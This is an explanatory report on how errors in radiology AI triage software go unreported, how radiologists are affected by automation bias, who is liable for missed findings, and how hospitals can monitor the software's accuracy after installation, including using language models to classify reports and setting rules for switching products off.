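**Late or undelivered alerts.** The WAVE Clinical Platform lets staff monitor patients' heart rates and alarms remotely. MAUDE has only two reports on it, both describing a failure to send emergency alerts to the intended recipients. Neither failure led to severe harm. Babic and colleagues use the case to show that a device with very few reports can still have a potentially fatal fault. Radiology triage alerts also depend on servers, phones and on-call lists.

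One device in the recall data could bring up another patient's images when a user compared scans. In a triage system, a mix-up of this kind would move a healthy patient's scan to the front of the queue while the scan showing a bleed waited behind it. A radiologist who found nothing on the flagged scan would probably assume it was an ordinary false flag and have no reason to look for the other patient. Two other devices were recalled because images could appear flipped. That might not change whether a head CT gets flagged, but it could put a tumour on the wrong side in a draft report.

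**Misuse.** A heart monitor sold to consumers provides the nearest parallel to the FDA's concern about untested arteries. Five users were having a heart attack when the device showed a normal heart rhythm. The result may well have been correct, because the device checks for rhythm disorders and cannot detect heart attacks. At least one of the five delayed seeking help. The manufacturer blamed user error and pointed to the labelling. Hospital doctors are better placed to know a product's limits, but the FDA's letter suggests that some do not know them.

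Of the 266 reports, 18 involved misuse or other problems with use, and 10 of those involved harm, compared with 33 of the 248 device failures. This suggests that problems with use are more dangerous than malfunctions, but the difference may be partly due to how cases come to be reported. People report device failures whether or not anyone is hurt, but may notice misuse only after a patient has been harmed.

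### Why a missed flag seldom leads to a report

Suppose the software had missed the bleed in the man who fell and hit his head. His scan keeps its place in the queue, and forty minutes later a radiologist opens it, sees the bleed and phones the emergency doctor. The case seems ordinary to the radiologist, who reports the bleed and has no reason to mention the software. Nobody discovers the miss unless someone later compares the report with the software's result.

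Most of the other kinds of failure are just as hard to see from the reading room:

| Failure | What staff see at the time | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | An unflagged scan | Comparing flags with final reports |
| False flag | A flag on a scan with no emergency | The radiologist's own reading |
| Scan never analysed | An unflagged scan | Comparing scans taken with results received |
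| Alert late or lost | Nothing, or an alert about a scan already read | Checking delivery times |
| Wrong patient | What looks like a false flag | Checking the other patient's scan |
| Misuse | Nothing unusual | Often only harm to a patient |

The one failure that radiologists reliably notice is the false flag, which they have least reason to report, because dismissing it takes seconds.

Even if the radiologist notices the miss, it may not count as a malfunction. A product with 90% sensitivity will miss one bleed in ten while performing exactly as described in its clearance file and label. Babic and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can call that an error, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30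 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but no single case would have shown it.

At Emory, the software was less sensitive to clots in the left lung than in the right. Each missed clot was unremarkable on its own, and researchers found the pattern only by comparing thousands of scans. The FDA's MAUDE database has no category for such a pattern.

Harm from a missed flag is also hard to prove because it comes from delay. If the man with the head injury gets worse, the bleed itself is enough to explain it, and his doctors can't know whether he would have done better if his scan had been read half an hour sooner. Even the randomised trial in Houston was too small to show whether faster treatment improved recovery, so a hospital is unlikely to be able to tell for one patient. The hospital has a duty to report only if it suspects that the software contributed to a serious injury.

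Staff may also start ignoring a poor product. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical triage tool that doctors ignore because they find it useless. The doctors don't complain to the manufacturer, because being unhelpful isn't a malfunction, so the manufacturer has nothing to pass on to the FDA. The worst tools could therefore be among those with the fewest reported problems.

### What a low count is compatible with

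MAUDE doesn't record how many scans the software has analysed, so its reports alone can't be turned into a rate. Sebin and Karaman Sebin add that reports rarely distinguish problems with the AI from problems with the hardware, the data transfer or the people involved.

The FDA could receive two injury reports when triage software has injured 100 people, or when it has injured only two and staff have reported both. In an invented example, the software analyses a million head CTs, one in ten shows a bleed, and the software misses 10% of the bleeds, leaving 10,000 unflagged. If the delay seriously harms one in 100 of those patients, 100 people are injured. If staff recognise and report one in 50 of these injuries, the FDA receives two reports.

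The 433 clots that went unflagged at Emory also suggest that errors outnumber reports. Most of those patients probably came to no harm from the wait, but an ordinary, fairly accurate product can make this many errors without anything happening that regulators would count as a failure.

Adverse-event reports don't reliably warn of recalls, so a lack of reports doesn't show that a device is safe. Ren and colleagues identified 43 devices that companies had recalled, either to correct or to withdraw them. For 22 of these, they found no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice on the websites of regulators in 18 European countries. They searched by manufacturer and device name, so they may have missed some reports that used other names.

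Newer products have had less time to accumulate adverse-event reports and recalls. Lin and colleagues found adverse-event reports for 7.1% of the devices cleared before 2021 and 2.0% of those cleared later, a difference that may reflect shorter time on the market more than better design. Half of the recalls in the study by Ren and colleagues came more than 458 days after the FDA had authorised the device. All of these datasets end in 2024 or earlier, so they don't cover the multi-finding products that the FDA cleared in 2026.

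The report-drafting models at Radiology Partners would not appear in MAUDE reports either, because MAUDE is for devices on the market and these models are investigational. If one of their drafts led to an injury, the radiologist would normally notify the study's sponsor and its review board, whose records are not public in the way MAUDE's are.

Other cases may be recorded only in court files, coroners' findings or hospitals' own incident systems, which these reviews do not cover. Even in those records, the software's involvement could be hard to find. A hospital that investigates a brain bleed that was read late may well file it as a delayed diagnosis, and the product's name will not appear unless somebody asked at the time whether the software had flagged the scan.

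## Do radiologists catch the system's errors, and who is liable for a miss?

In Moscow, radiologists who could see the software's results corrected almost all of its errors on head CTs. Readers did much worse in experiments where researchers deliberately showed them wrong results. A radiologist who overrules a correct flag also takes a legal risk. Mock jurors found against such a radiologist more often than against one who missed the same bleed without any software. Courts have decided very little about liability in these cases so far.

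### What a human check needs

Radiologists can catch the software's errors only if they read the images independently. A radiologist who goes straight to a marked spot, or skims a scan because it has no flag, mostly repeats the software's answer. Independent reading takes time, so a hospital that allows less time per scan because software has already analyzed it weakens the check it relies on.

Radiologists also need to know where the software tends to fail. If they know it flags calcium as blood and misses thin subdural bleeds, they can dismiss a bright speck quickly and look harder along the inside of the skull. Finally, they have to be free to disagree with the software, which is difficult if they might later have to defend every overruled flag in court.

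Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Their standard for the best oversight is demanding. People must override wrong outputs and trust correct ones, so that they and the software do better together than either would alone.

Automation bias leads people to accept the software's output too readily. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a paper by five radiology societies, also describes the opposite tendency, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice. Alert fatigue has a similar effect, because staff who receive many false alerts respond less to all alerts. Changing the software's alert threshold can't fix both problems, because a setting that reduces false alerts also leaves more emergencies unflagged, and a reader who trusts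 the software too much may miss them.

### When the software raises a false flag

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of automation bias in nine readers in Munich. Three were residents with a year or less of experience in brain imaging, three were qualified radiologists and three were neuroradiologists. Each read 20 MRI scans of the brain arteries twice, once with the commercial product mdbrain and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the software had marked at least one normal vessel as an aneurysm. When using the software, the readers looked at its marks before the original images.

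Each group gave 30 ratings of the falsely marked vessels. The residents rated a vessel as certainly normal 19 times without the software but only 7 times with it, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. The qualified radiologists' "certainly normal" ratings fell from 18 to 14, a change that could be due to chance. The neuroradiologists gave 19 such ratings both with and without the software.

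The software also helped the residents, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, specificity stayed at 79%, and the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. A department might reasonably accept some extra follow-up scans for these gains, though a false positive can also lead to an invasive test with its own risks.

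The bias was probably somewhat larger in the study than it would be in practice, because before the first session the researchers showed the readers five examples in which the software was right, partly to build trust. Each group also had only three readers, so the neuroradiologists' resistance to the bias could reflect how careful those three were rather than their experience.

### When the software wrongly stays silent

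Many readers in the study by Kim and colleagues assumed that a commercial product must have been tuned for high sensitivity, and they worried little about what it might miss. Some also said that having the software made people complacent. These comments suggest a risk, but the study did not test missed aneurysms.

In a pilot study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities when they had no AI result. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed 20.7% to 33.0%, depending on the version of the experiment. Wrong positive results raised their false positives from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%. The 51.4% is so high that the images must have been unusually difficult or the readers unusually cautious, so the exact figures would not carry over to a hospital.

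Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. The review also raises the concern that fluent, confident text in draft reports might worsen this bias toward the AI's suggestions, but the studies it covers did not test this.

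In Moscow, by contrast, radiologists could see the software's output and still found all 45 bleeds it had missed. Their true miss rate for such bleeds could still be as high as about 6%, and the experts may have overlooked some bleeds that both the software and the radiologists missed, but a rate of 20% or more is hard to reconcile with this result.

One possible explanation is that radiologists in Moscow saw false flags so often that they did not rely on the software. If so, automation bias could grow as products improve, because radiologists would have fewer reminders that the software makes mistakes.

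### How much bias would cancel the benefit?

Bias does not automatically make a radiologist with software worse than one without it. If *s* is the software's sensitivity, and radiologists miss a share *m*₁ of the emergencies it flags and *m*₂ of those it does not, the total share missed is:

*s* × *m*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *m*₂

In Moscow, radiologists missed 12 bleeds, all among the 1,056 that the software had flagged, so *m*₁ was about 1%. The table assumes that radiologists without software would miss 5% of emergencies, or 50 in 1,000. It shows how many they would miss with software if the lack of an alert did not affect them, and if it affected them as much as in the chest X-ray experiment.

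| Software's sensitivity | No bias (*m*₂ = 5%) | Lower X-ray figure (20.7%) | Higher X-ray figure (33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14 in 1,000 | 30 in 1,000 | 42 in 1,000 |
| 73.5% | 21 in 1,000 | 62 in 1,000 | 95 in 1,000 |

With 90% sensitivity, the software would help even a heavily biased radiologist. In the second row, which uses the sensitivity Emory measured for unsuspected lung clots, the same bias would leave patients worse off than with no software. The example is simplified, since the emergencies that software misses tend to be small and harder for radiologists to find too. But it suggests that the less sensitive a product is, the more it matters that radiologists read unflagged scans with full attention.

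### Are the two better together?

In all 12 cases of missed bleeds in Moscow, a radiologist either rejected a correct flag or never looked at the software's result, since using the software was optional. Even so, radiologists with the software performed much better than the software alone.

Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Yun and colleagues in which AI assistance raised accuracy in detecting brain bleeding by 2.8% for radiologists and 3.2% for other doctors, compared with unaided reading. An older study, *Deep Learning System Boosts Radiologist Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, also found an improvement.

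*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* compares how two radiologists and three AI products each assessed 3,902 head CTs, 176 of which showed a bleed. The products flagged 24 bleeds, about one in seven, that the first radiologist had missed. The second radiologist found 16 of those 24, so a second human reader would have provided much of the same benefit, at far greater expense. The total would not include any bleed that all five missed.

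These results come from combining independent readings after the fact. In practice, the first radiologist would have had to notice each flag and believe it. The Alabama study, which compared radiologists working with and without software, found no gain in accuracy. *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues, 2025) found that, on MRI, reading times were longer with AI for both junior and senior radiologists and sensitivity did not improve significantly for either group. This contradicts the Munich study on both points. Assistance seems to help most when readers are inexperienced or would otherwise miss a fair number of findings.

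### Reading before the flag or after it

Radiologists can help keep their judgment independent by forming an opinion before they see the software's result. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, Bernstein and colleagues expect this to reduce automation bias and anchoring, the tendency to cling to the first information received. They acknowledge that reading twice may take longer and that the gain in accuracy is theoretical.

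Interpreting the image before seeing the AI's output does not entirely remove the bias. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted plain X-rays, then saw the AI's feedback and could change their answer. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. These losses are much smaller than in the mammography experiment, but the images and readers also differed, so reading order may not explain the gap.

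Radiologists can also anchor on their own first opinion. After deciding that a scan is normal, they may be slower to accept a correct flag, especially if most flags are false.

The extra time can be small if the radiologist takes a second look only at scans where their reading differs from the software's result. In the earlier example of 1,000 head CTs with 100 bleeds, 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a radiologist who read every scan correctly would differ from the software on about 55 scans (45 false flags and 10 missed bleeds).

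Ideally, radiologists would form an opinion before seeing the software's result, but triage software has to flag a scan before it is read in order to move it up the queue. A radiologist who finds a routine scan at the top of the worklist can guess that the software flagged it. A department could still hide preview images, marks and the text of draft reports until the radiologist has recorded an opinion. Hiding draft reports would lose some of the time saved, but the drafts would still reduce dictation.

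### The cost of false flags

*Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) examined 61,704 head CTs from a large US practice whose radiologists read scans remotely, and compared reading times before and after the practice introduced AI. Weissflog and colleagues report from this study that falsely flagged scans took about 1 minute 14 seconds longer to read, and that scans with a bleed the software missed took 1 minute 5 seconds longer.

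Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite an average reading time of 8 minutes 25 seconds for a head CT without abnormalities, so a false flag would add about 15% to the reading time. Some of the extra time may be due to the scan rather than the flag, because the calcium deposits and image artefacts that often cause false flags would also slow down an unaided reader.

The time radiologists spend on false flags for each correct one depends on how common bleeds are. In the earlier example with 10 bleeds in 1,000 scans, the tool raised about 50 false flags and 9 correct ones. At 74 seconds each, the false flags take about an hour, or nearly 7 minutes per correct flag. That is little time to spend catching a bleed that radiologists would have missed, but they would have found most of the nine without the tool.

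Radiologists who use these flags daily are not enthusiastic about them. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists in a national teleradiology practice who used CINA, a bleeding detector from the French company Avicenna.AI.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
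| False flags are rare enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| Time spent on false flags outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| The AI has reduced my reading time | 10.8% |
| The AI makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35.4% |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| I look less thoroughly after a negative AI result | 6.2% |
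| Frequent false flags make me second-guess my decisions | 30.8% |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 32.3% |

About half of the neuroradiologists agreed that the time spent on false flags outweighed the AI's benefits, compared with about a quarter of the other radiologists. Several respondents complained in the comments that results were late or missing when they dictated the report. One asked the practice to remove the AI completely, while another called it great.

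The 6.2% is only four people, and it probably understates automation bias, since a radiologist who has stopped looking carefully may not realize it. The survey also measures opinions about only one version of one product, and radiologists annoyed by the software may have been more likely to respond.

Almost none of the respondents trusted the software when it disagreed with them, yet nearly a third second-guessed themselves and nearly a third felt legally exposed if they overruled it. A radiologist may therefore act on a flag without believing it is correct.

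### What mock juries decided

Experiments give that legal worry some support. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, 23 November 2026) reported on simulated malpractice cases published in the journal *NEJM AI*. The study appeared in June 2025, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues recruited more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors and read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer on CT. Some versions of the case mentioned no AI. In others, the AI had either detected the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rates.

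A second experiment used the same brain-bleed case but varied when the radiologist saw the AI's result. *Nature Health* published it in March 2026, and an earlier preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gives the details. In the case, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags a bleed on the head CT, but the radiologist sees none, and the patient receives a clot-dissolving drug and suffers irreversible brain damage. The experiment randomly assigned its 282 participants to one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, and in the other, they read it first without the AI and then again with it.

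| Brain-bleed case | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew its error rate | about 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI flagged it, radiologist read once (second experiment) | 74.7% |
| AI flagged it, radiologist read before and after (second experiment) | 52.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had detected the cancer. For a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, the second experiment got almost exactly the same result as the first, so the finding is unlikely to be due to chance. When the radiologist read the scan twice, the share of jurors who sided with the patient fell by about 22 percentage points, to roughly the level for a radiologist who had no AI.

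In both versions of the second experiment, the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm. Jurors seem to have judged how much care the radiologist took, as negligence law requires, and to have seen an independent first reading as more careful. A hospital could therefore lower its radiologists' legal risk by having them read each scan independently first, even if reading twice caught no additional bleeds.

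Telling jurors the error rate also helped the radiologist. The table's third row gives the false omission rate, the share of unflagged scans that contain the finding. For a radiologist who overruled a flag, the share of flags that are false would be more relevant. In a clinic where six flags in seven are false, dismissing one is usually the right decision, but a radiologist can tell a jury this only if the hospital has measured how many of its flags are false.

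Participants in these experiments read a short description, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. In the second experiment, participants judged only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, but a patient in court also has to prove that the error caused the injury. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

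### A reason to agree with the software

If jurors punish disagreement with a correct flag, the legally safest course for a radiologist is to act on every flag. Suppose a radiologist is 99% sure that each of 100 flags is false. Ordering a repeat scan for all 100 patients would find one bleed and give 99 people an unnecessary scan. The patients and their insurers would bear the cost of those scans, while the radiologist would avoid the one miss that might lead to a lawsuit.

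Bernstein told Axios that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine. Two of the nine readers in Munich said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up an aneurysm the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was there. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of a positive AI result, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing.

The legal incentive to hedge also weakens the human check, because a radiologist who acts on it is no longer giving an independent opinion. If the report then mentions a possible bleed, the hospital may count a false flag as correct when it measures the software's accuracy.

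If a flag arrives after the radiologist has signed the report, the hospital's records show a disagreement that the radiologist never had a chance to consider. Several of the teleradiologists commented on legal risks of this kind, and one feared that the software could "frame" them. A record of when each result arrived and when the radiologist first opened it would help the radiologist answer an accusation of ignoring the flag.

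### Who should pay when a patient is harmed?

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants doctors to bear less of the liability. In early November 2026 it published a brief that sets out separate responsibilities for doctors, developers and healthcare organisations. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the AMA's argument that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they have so little control over how others build and install it.

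A week later, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy on the subject. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA wants federal and state laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose performance data. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the policy would also protect doctors who choose not to use a tool or decline its recommendation.

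That last protection addresses the incentive to agree with every flag. But a broad version could also protect a radiologist who ignored a correct flag without checking the scan properly, and the patient would then need someone else to sue. The AMA says vendors should be liable for defective products, and hospitals, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible when they require someone to use a product that causes harm. Triage software often runs automatically on every eligible scan, so many radiologists could argue that the hospital required them to use it.

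Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how the systems perform, because it can be hard to find flaws in software whose workings are hidden. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's risk. Its position is about regulation, but it also matters for lawsuits, because less monitoring after sale would leave an injured patient with less evidence of a defect.

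According to Axios, Johns Hopkins researchers noted in *JAMA Health Forum* that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers suggest this is because doctors appear to control how the technology is used.

### What courts have decided

Radiology has few legal precedents. The closest case Axios describes is a wrongful death suit in Alabama over software that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer was not held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

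Companies that sell triage software could make a similar argument, since their products' intended use also leaves the reading to a radiologist. This safeguard protects patients, but it also helps a company argue that the doctor made the decision. One state's ruling on a different kind of product does not settle how other courts would treat that defence. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that courts around the country are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

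In England and Wales, a patient may find it harder to sue the developer. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but Phillips (2026) explains in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that courts there have held that software is not a "product" under the Act. AI built into a physical product may be covered, so the same detection program could be covered inside a CT scanner but not on a hospital server. The law is not entirely settled, and the Law Commission plans to review it. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, fears its members will become a "liability sink" for errors in systems they barely control. EU legislators are extending product liability law to cover AI.

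The mock trials do not cover a delay caused by triage software, as in the earlier example of the man whose bleed went unflagged. The radiologist who eventually reads his scan correctly has made no error, and the company can point to the miss rate disclosed on its label. The hospital may be the most natural defendant because it chose the threshold and the rule that reorders the queue, but the man's lawyers would still have to prove that the delay harmed him.

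## How can a hospital find errors after installation?

A hospital can find most of its triage software's errors by comparing each result with the radiologist's report on the same scan, and a language model can now do most of this work. But a single hospital may need more than a year to notice a moderate fall in sensitivity, and the comparison cannot find emergencies that both the software and the radiologist missed.

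### Old scans first, then a silent trial

In 2026, the American College of Radiology's council approved a practice parameter for imaging AI. It recommends that a hospital decide what accuracy it requires, then test the AI on local scans before launch. The scans should come from different makes of scanner and include poor-quality and low-dose images.

Archived scans suit this test well. An average facility in Emory's network finds about eight clots a month on scans for suspected PE, so two years of its archive contain about 190 positive scans, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 87% to within about 5 percentage points. The radiologists also wrote those reports before they had AI flags, so the reports are a more independent reference than any written after launch.

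The hospital needs a silent trial to test the route that live scans take to the software, because an archive test doesn't cover it. In a silent trial, the software analyses live scans but the radiologists don't see the results. Every model on the platform that Kadoury and colleagues describe goes through this stage before its output reaches clinicians. A few weeks should show whether the right scans arrive, how many analyses fail, and whether flags would have come before a radiologist opened the scan. That is far too short to measure sensitivity at a single hospital.

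During a silent trial, the software will sometimes flag a bleed that the radiologist has missed, and the radiologist will not see the warning, so someone outside the reading room should review disagreements between the two every day. These cases also show how often radiologists miss bleeds unaided, which is much harder to measure once they can see the flags.

### Counting scans

The simplest check is to compare the number of eligible scans with the number the software analysed and the number of results that arrived. The Penn team found its 481 missing scans this way. The check doesn't require a doctor or a judgement about whether a flag was right.

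Counting the scans that get no AI result can also reveal a breakdown within a day. Suppose a hospital does 60 head CTs a day and the AI normally gives no result for about five. If an update to one scanner makes the AI reject its images, that number might jump to 20, which is hard to overlook. The software's accuracy figures might not change, because they usually cover only the scans it analysed.

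*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to monitor Viz.ai's bleeding detector at 14 hospitals. The researchers collected results on 29,766 head CTs but did not record how many analyses had failed.

### Reviewing the disagreements

In a discordance review, someone re-examines the scans on which the software and the radiologist's report disagree. At Emory, the software missed 433 clots and raised 236 false flags, so a review would cover about 670 of 30,678 scans, or 2.2%. At five minutes each, reviewing the 28 scans a month from 17 facilities would take a little over two hours.

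A less specific product creates more work. In Poitiers, the bleeding-detection software's results differed from the reference reading on 57 of 682 scans (8.4%), nearly four times Emory's rate.

The reviewer has to decide what caused each disagreement. If the radiologist was wrong, someone has to call the treating doctor and correct the report. Other disagreements arise because the report was unclear or the comparison program misread it.

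Mansuri and colleagues did not re-read the disputed scans from Emory because they considered it unfeasible for a study of that size. They also argued that one extra reader could not settle the subtle cases, because radiologists often disagree about them. The first objection is about staffing, and re-reading the two-year backlog would take about 56 hours at five minutes a scan. The second is harder to answer because, although a single reviewer can identify clear errors, a faint clot in a small artery may need a panel, and even a panel may not agree.

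### Letting a language model read the reports

A hospital can have a language model sort the reports, as the Emory researchers did, and then use a simple program to compare each answer with the flag. Nobody has to read all 30,678 reports to find those 670 disagreements. The researchers refined their instructions to the model on 300 reports and finalized the wording before testing it.

The method works on a large scale. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) covered 332,809 head CTs from 37 US practices over about six months. Hospitals could instead ask radiologists to confirm or reject each AI result as they read, but Flanders and colleagues write that radiologists often resist this and comply poorly.

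The language model makes errors of its own, and a small error rate can badly distort the result. Suppose software analyses 10,000 head CTs, of which 500 show a bleed, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The language model recognises every report of a bleed but misreads 1% of the other 9,500 reports as positive:

| | True | As measured |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 500 | 595 |
| Flagged | 450 | 455 |
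| Missed | 50 | 140 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 76% |

The software correctly left most of the 95 scans with misread reports unflagged, so about 90 of them look like misses. Specificity stays at 95% because those 95 scans are only 1% of the 9,500.

The distortion also depends on how common bleeds are. If the same 10,000 scans contained 250 bleeds, the measured sensitivity would be 66%. A hospital that started running more outpatient scans through the software could therefore see an alarming drop in measured sensitivity even though the software was detecting bleeds as well as before.

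Discordance review corrects most false misses, since each one appears as a disagreement and the reviewer will see that the report was negative. It doesn't correct the opposite error, where the radiologist reported a bleed, the software missed it and the language model misread the report as negative. The two results then agree, so nobody reviews the case. The hospital has to check a sample of the agreements to find these errors.

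Reports can also be too vague for anyone to classify. Flanders and colleagues had two radiologists check 1,726 report summaries, mainly from scans with disagreements, and 236 (14%) were ambiguous or incomplete. For example, "no change" alone doesn't show whether there was a bleed to begin with. The language models also often mistook swelling or blood on the scalp for bleeding inside the skull, probably because the instructions only specified "intracranial". Among the clear summaries that reported a bleed, the best single model recognised 85%. The cases were chosen to be difficult, so it would do better on ordinary reports.

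The choice of language model changed how good the triage software appeared. Flanders and colleagues compared the software's results with language models' readings of the reports, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same scans, the software scored 0.52 against GPT-4o alone and 0.57 against the majority vote of nine models. The researchers conclude that a group of models is more reliable than one. That may well be right, but closer agreement with the software does not prove it, because the group could also agree more closely by making the same mistakes as the software.

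Rohren and colleagues had fewer problems with vague reports. According to Flanders and colleagues, a manual review of 200 flagged scans in that study found no ambiguous reports and only one bleed that the language model had failed to recognise. But the 200 were a random sample of flagged scans, not a set of disagreements. Reviewers can use such a sample to estimate how many flags are right, but not how many bleeds went unflagged.

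### How long a decline stays hidden

Software can lose accuracy after installation when a hospital buys a new scanner, changes a scanning protocol or starts treating different patients. This decline is hard to see because the number of missed scans also varies by chance from month to month.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether sensitivity has fallen from 87% to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if the fall is real. If *p*₀ is the old sensitivity and *p*₁ the new one, the number of positive scans it needs is approximately:

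*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

This gives 162 positive scans. The hospital would expect about 21 misses among them at the old sensitivity and 32 at the new one. It should investigate if it finds 29 or more misses. The table shows how long it would take to collect enough scans at Emory's rate of 3,279 positive scans in two years.

| Fall from 87% to | Positive scans needed | All 17 facilities | One average facility |
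|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | about 825 | 6 months | 8½ years |
| 80% | 162 | 5 to 6 weeks | 20 months |
| 70% | about 31 | 1 week | 4 months |

A facility relying only on its own data could miss 20% of clots instead of 13% for most of two years before it had good reason to act. The table's estimates are somewhat optimistic because they treat the old sensitivity as exactly known. A hospital comparing two periods would need about 350 positive scans from each.

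These numbers are the main argument for pooling data from many hospitals. But a network needs to look at each facility's figures as well, because a pooled average can hide a local fault. If sensitivity dropped to 50% at one Emory facility and stayed at 87% elsewhere, the network's average would fall by only about 2 points. The facility's own figures would show the problem after about ten positive scans, or five to six weeks.

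Frequent testing produces false alarms. A hospital that tests each of 12 products every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, should expect one about every seven weeks even if all 12 are working normally. The hospital could use a stricter limit for each test, but it would then notice a real decline later. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for statistically valid monitoring.

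### Subgroups and software versions

An average can also hide poor performance in one group of patients or on one scanner. ACR recommends regular reports on subgroups, but small groups take even longer to assess. At Emory, outpatients aged 40 to 65 had 83 clots in two years across all 17 facilities. At that rate, it would take almost four years to reach the 162 clots needed to detect a fall from 87% to 80%.

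The labels are also less reliable. In the test set, Emory's language model recognised every report of an acute clot but only 86% of those that described an older one. Labelling errors can therefore account for part of an apparent difference between subgroups. A hospital that tests 20 subgroups at the 5% level should also expect one false alarm in each round.

Software updates are easier to check, if the hospital knows about them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software updates. ACR wants manufacturers to notify customers before installing a new version, and hospitals to record the version of every product they use. That record should also include the alert threshold, changes to the scanners, and the language model and instructions used for monitoring. Otherwise a hospital might mistake the effect of a new language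 model for a decline in the triage software's performance.

A hospital can also run the archived scans from its first local test through the new version. Suppose the old version caught 151 of 174 clots, and the new one misses 15 of those but finds three that the old one missed, so sensitivity falls from 87% to 80%. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this unfavorable to the new one would occur in fewer than 1 in 200 tests. Because both versions process the same scans, chance differences between patients don't affect the comparison, and the hospital would know within a day instead of 20 months. The manufacturer has to provide the new version for testing before it goes live, so the hospital should put this in the contract.

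### A rule for switching the software off

Monitoring helps patients only if somebody can act on the results. The American College of Radiology tells practices to decide who has the authority to take a product offline. It suggests considering specific stop rules for children, such as stopping when the software repeatedly receives scans of patients it isn't meant for. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend setting the limits in advance, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

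A hospital can switch the software off temporarily. On the platform of Kadoury and colleagues, a model that breaches the limits goes back to silent mode for another test, and the hospital returns to an earlier version if the problem persists. The software still produces results in silent mode, so the hospital can find out what went wrong.

Triage software is fairly safe to switch off, because radiologists read every scan anyway. The main danger is that staff aren't told and assume that no alerts means no urgent findings. The ACR recommends a plan for outages that includes telling staff what has stopped, for how long, and how to work in the meantime.

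### What neither the software nor the radiologist saw

A discordance review covers only scans where the AI's result and the radiologist's report disagree. If the AI and the radiologist both miss a clot, the scan has no flag and the report is negative, so the case is not included in the review.

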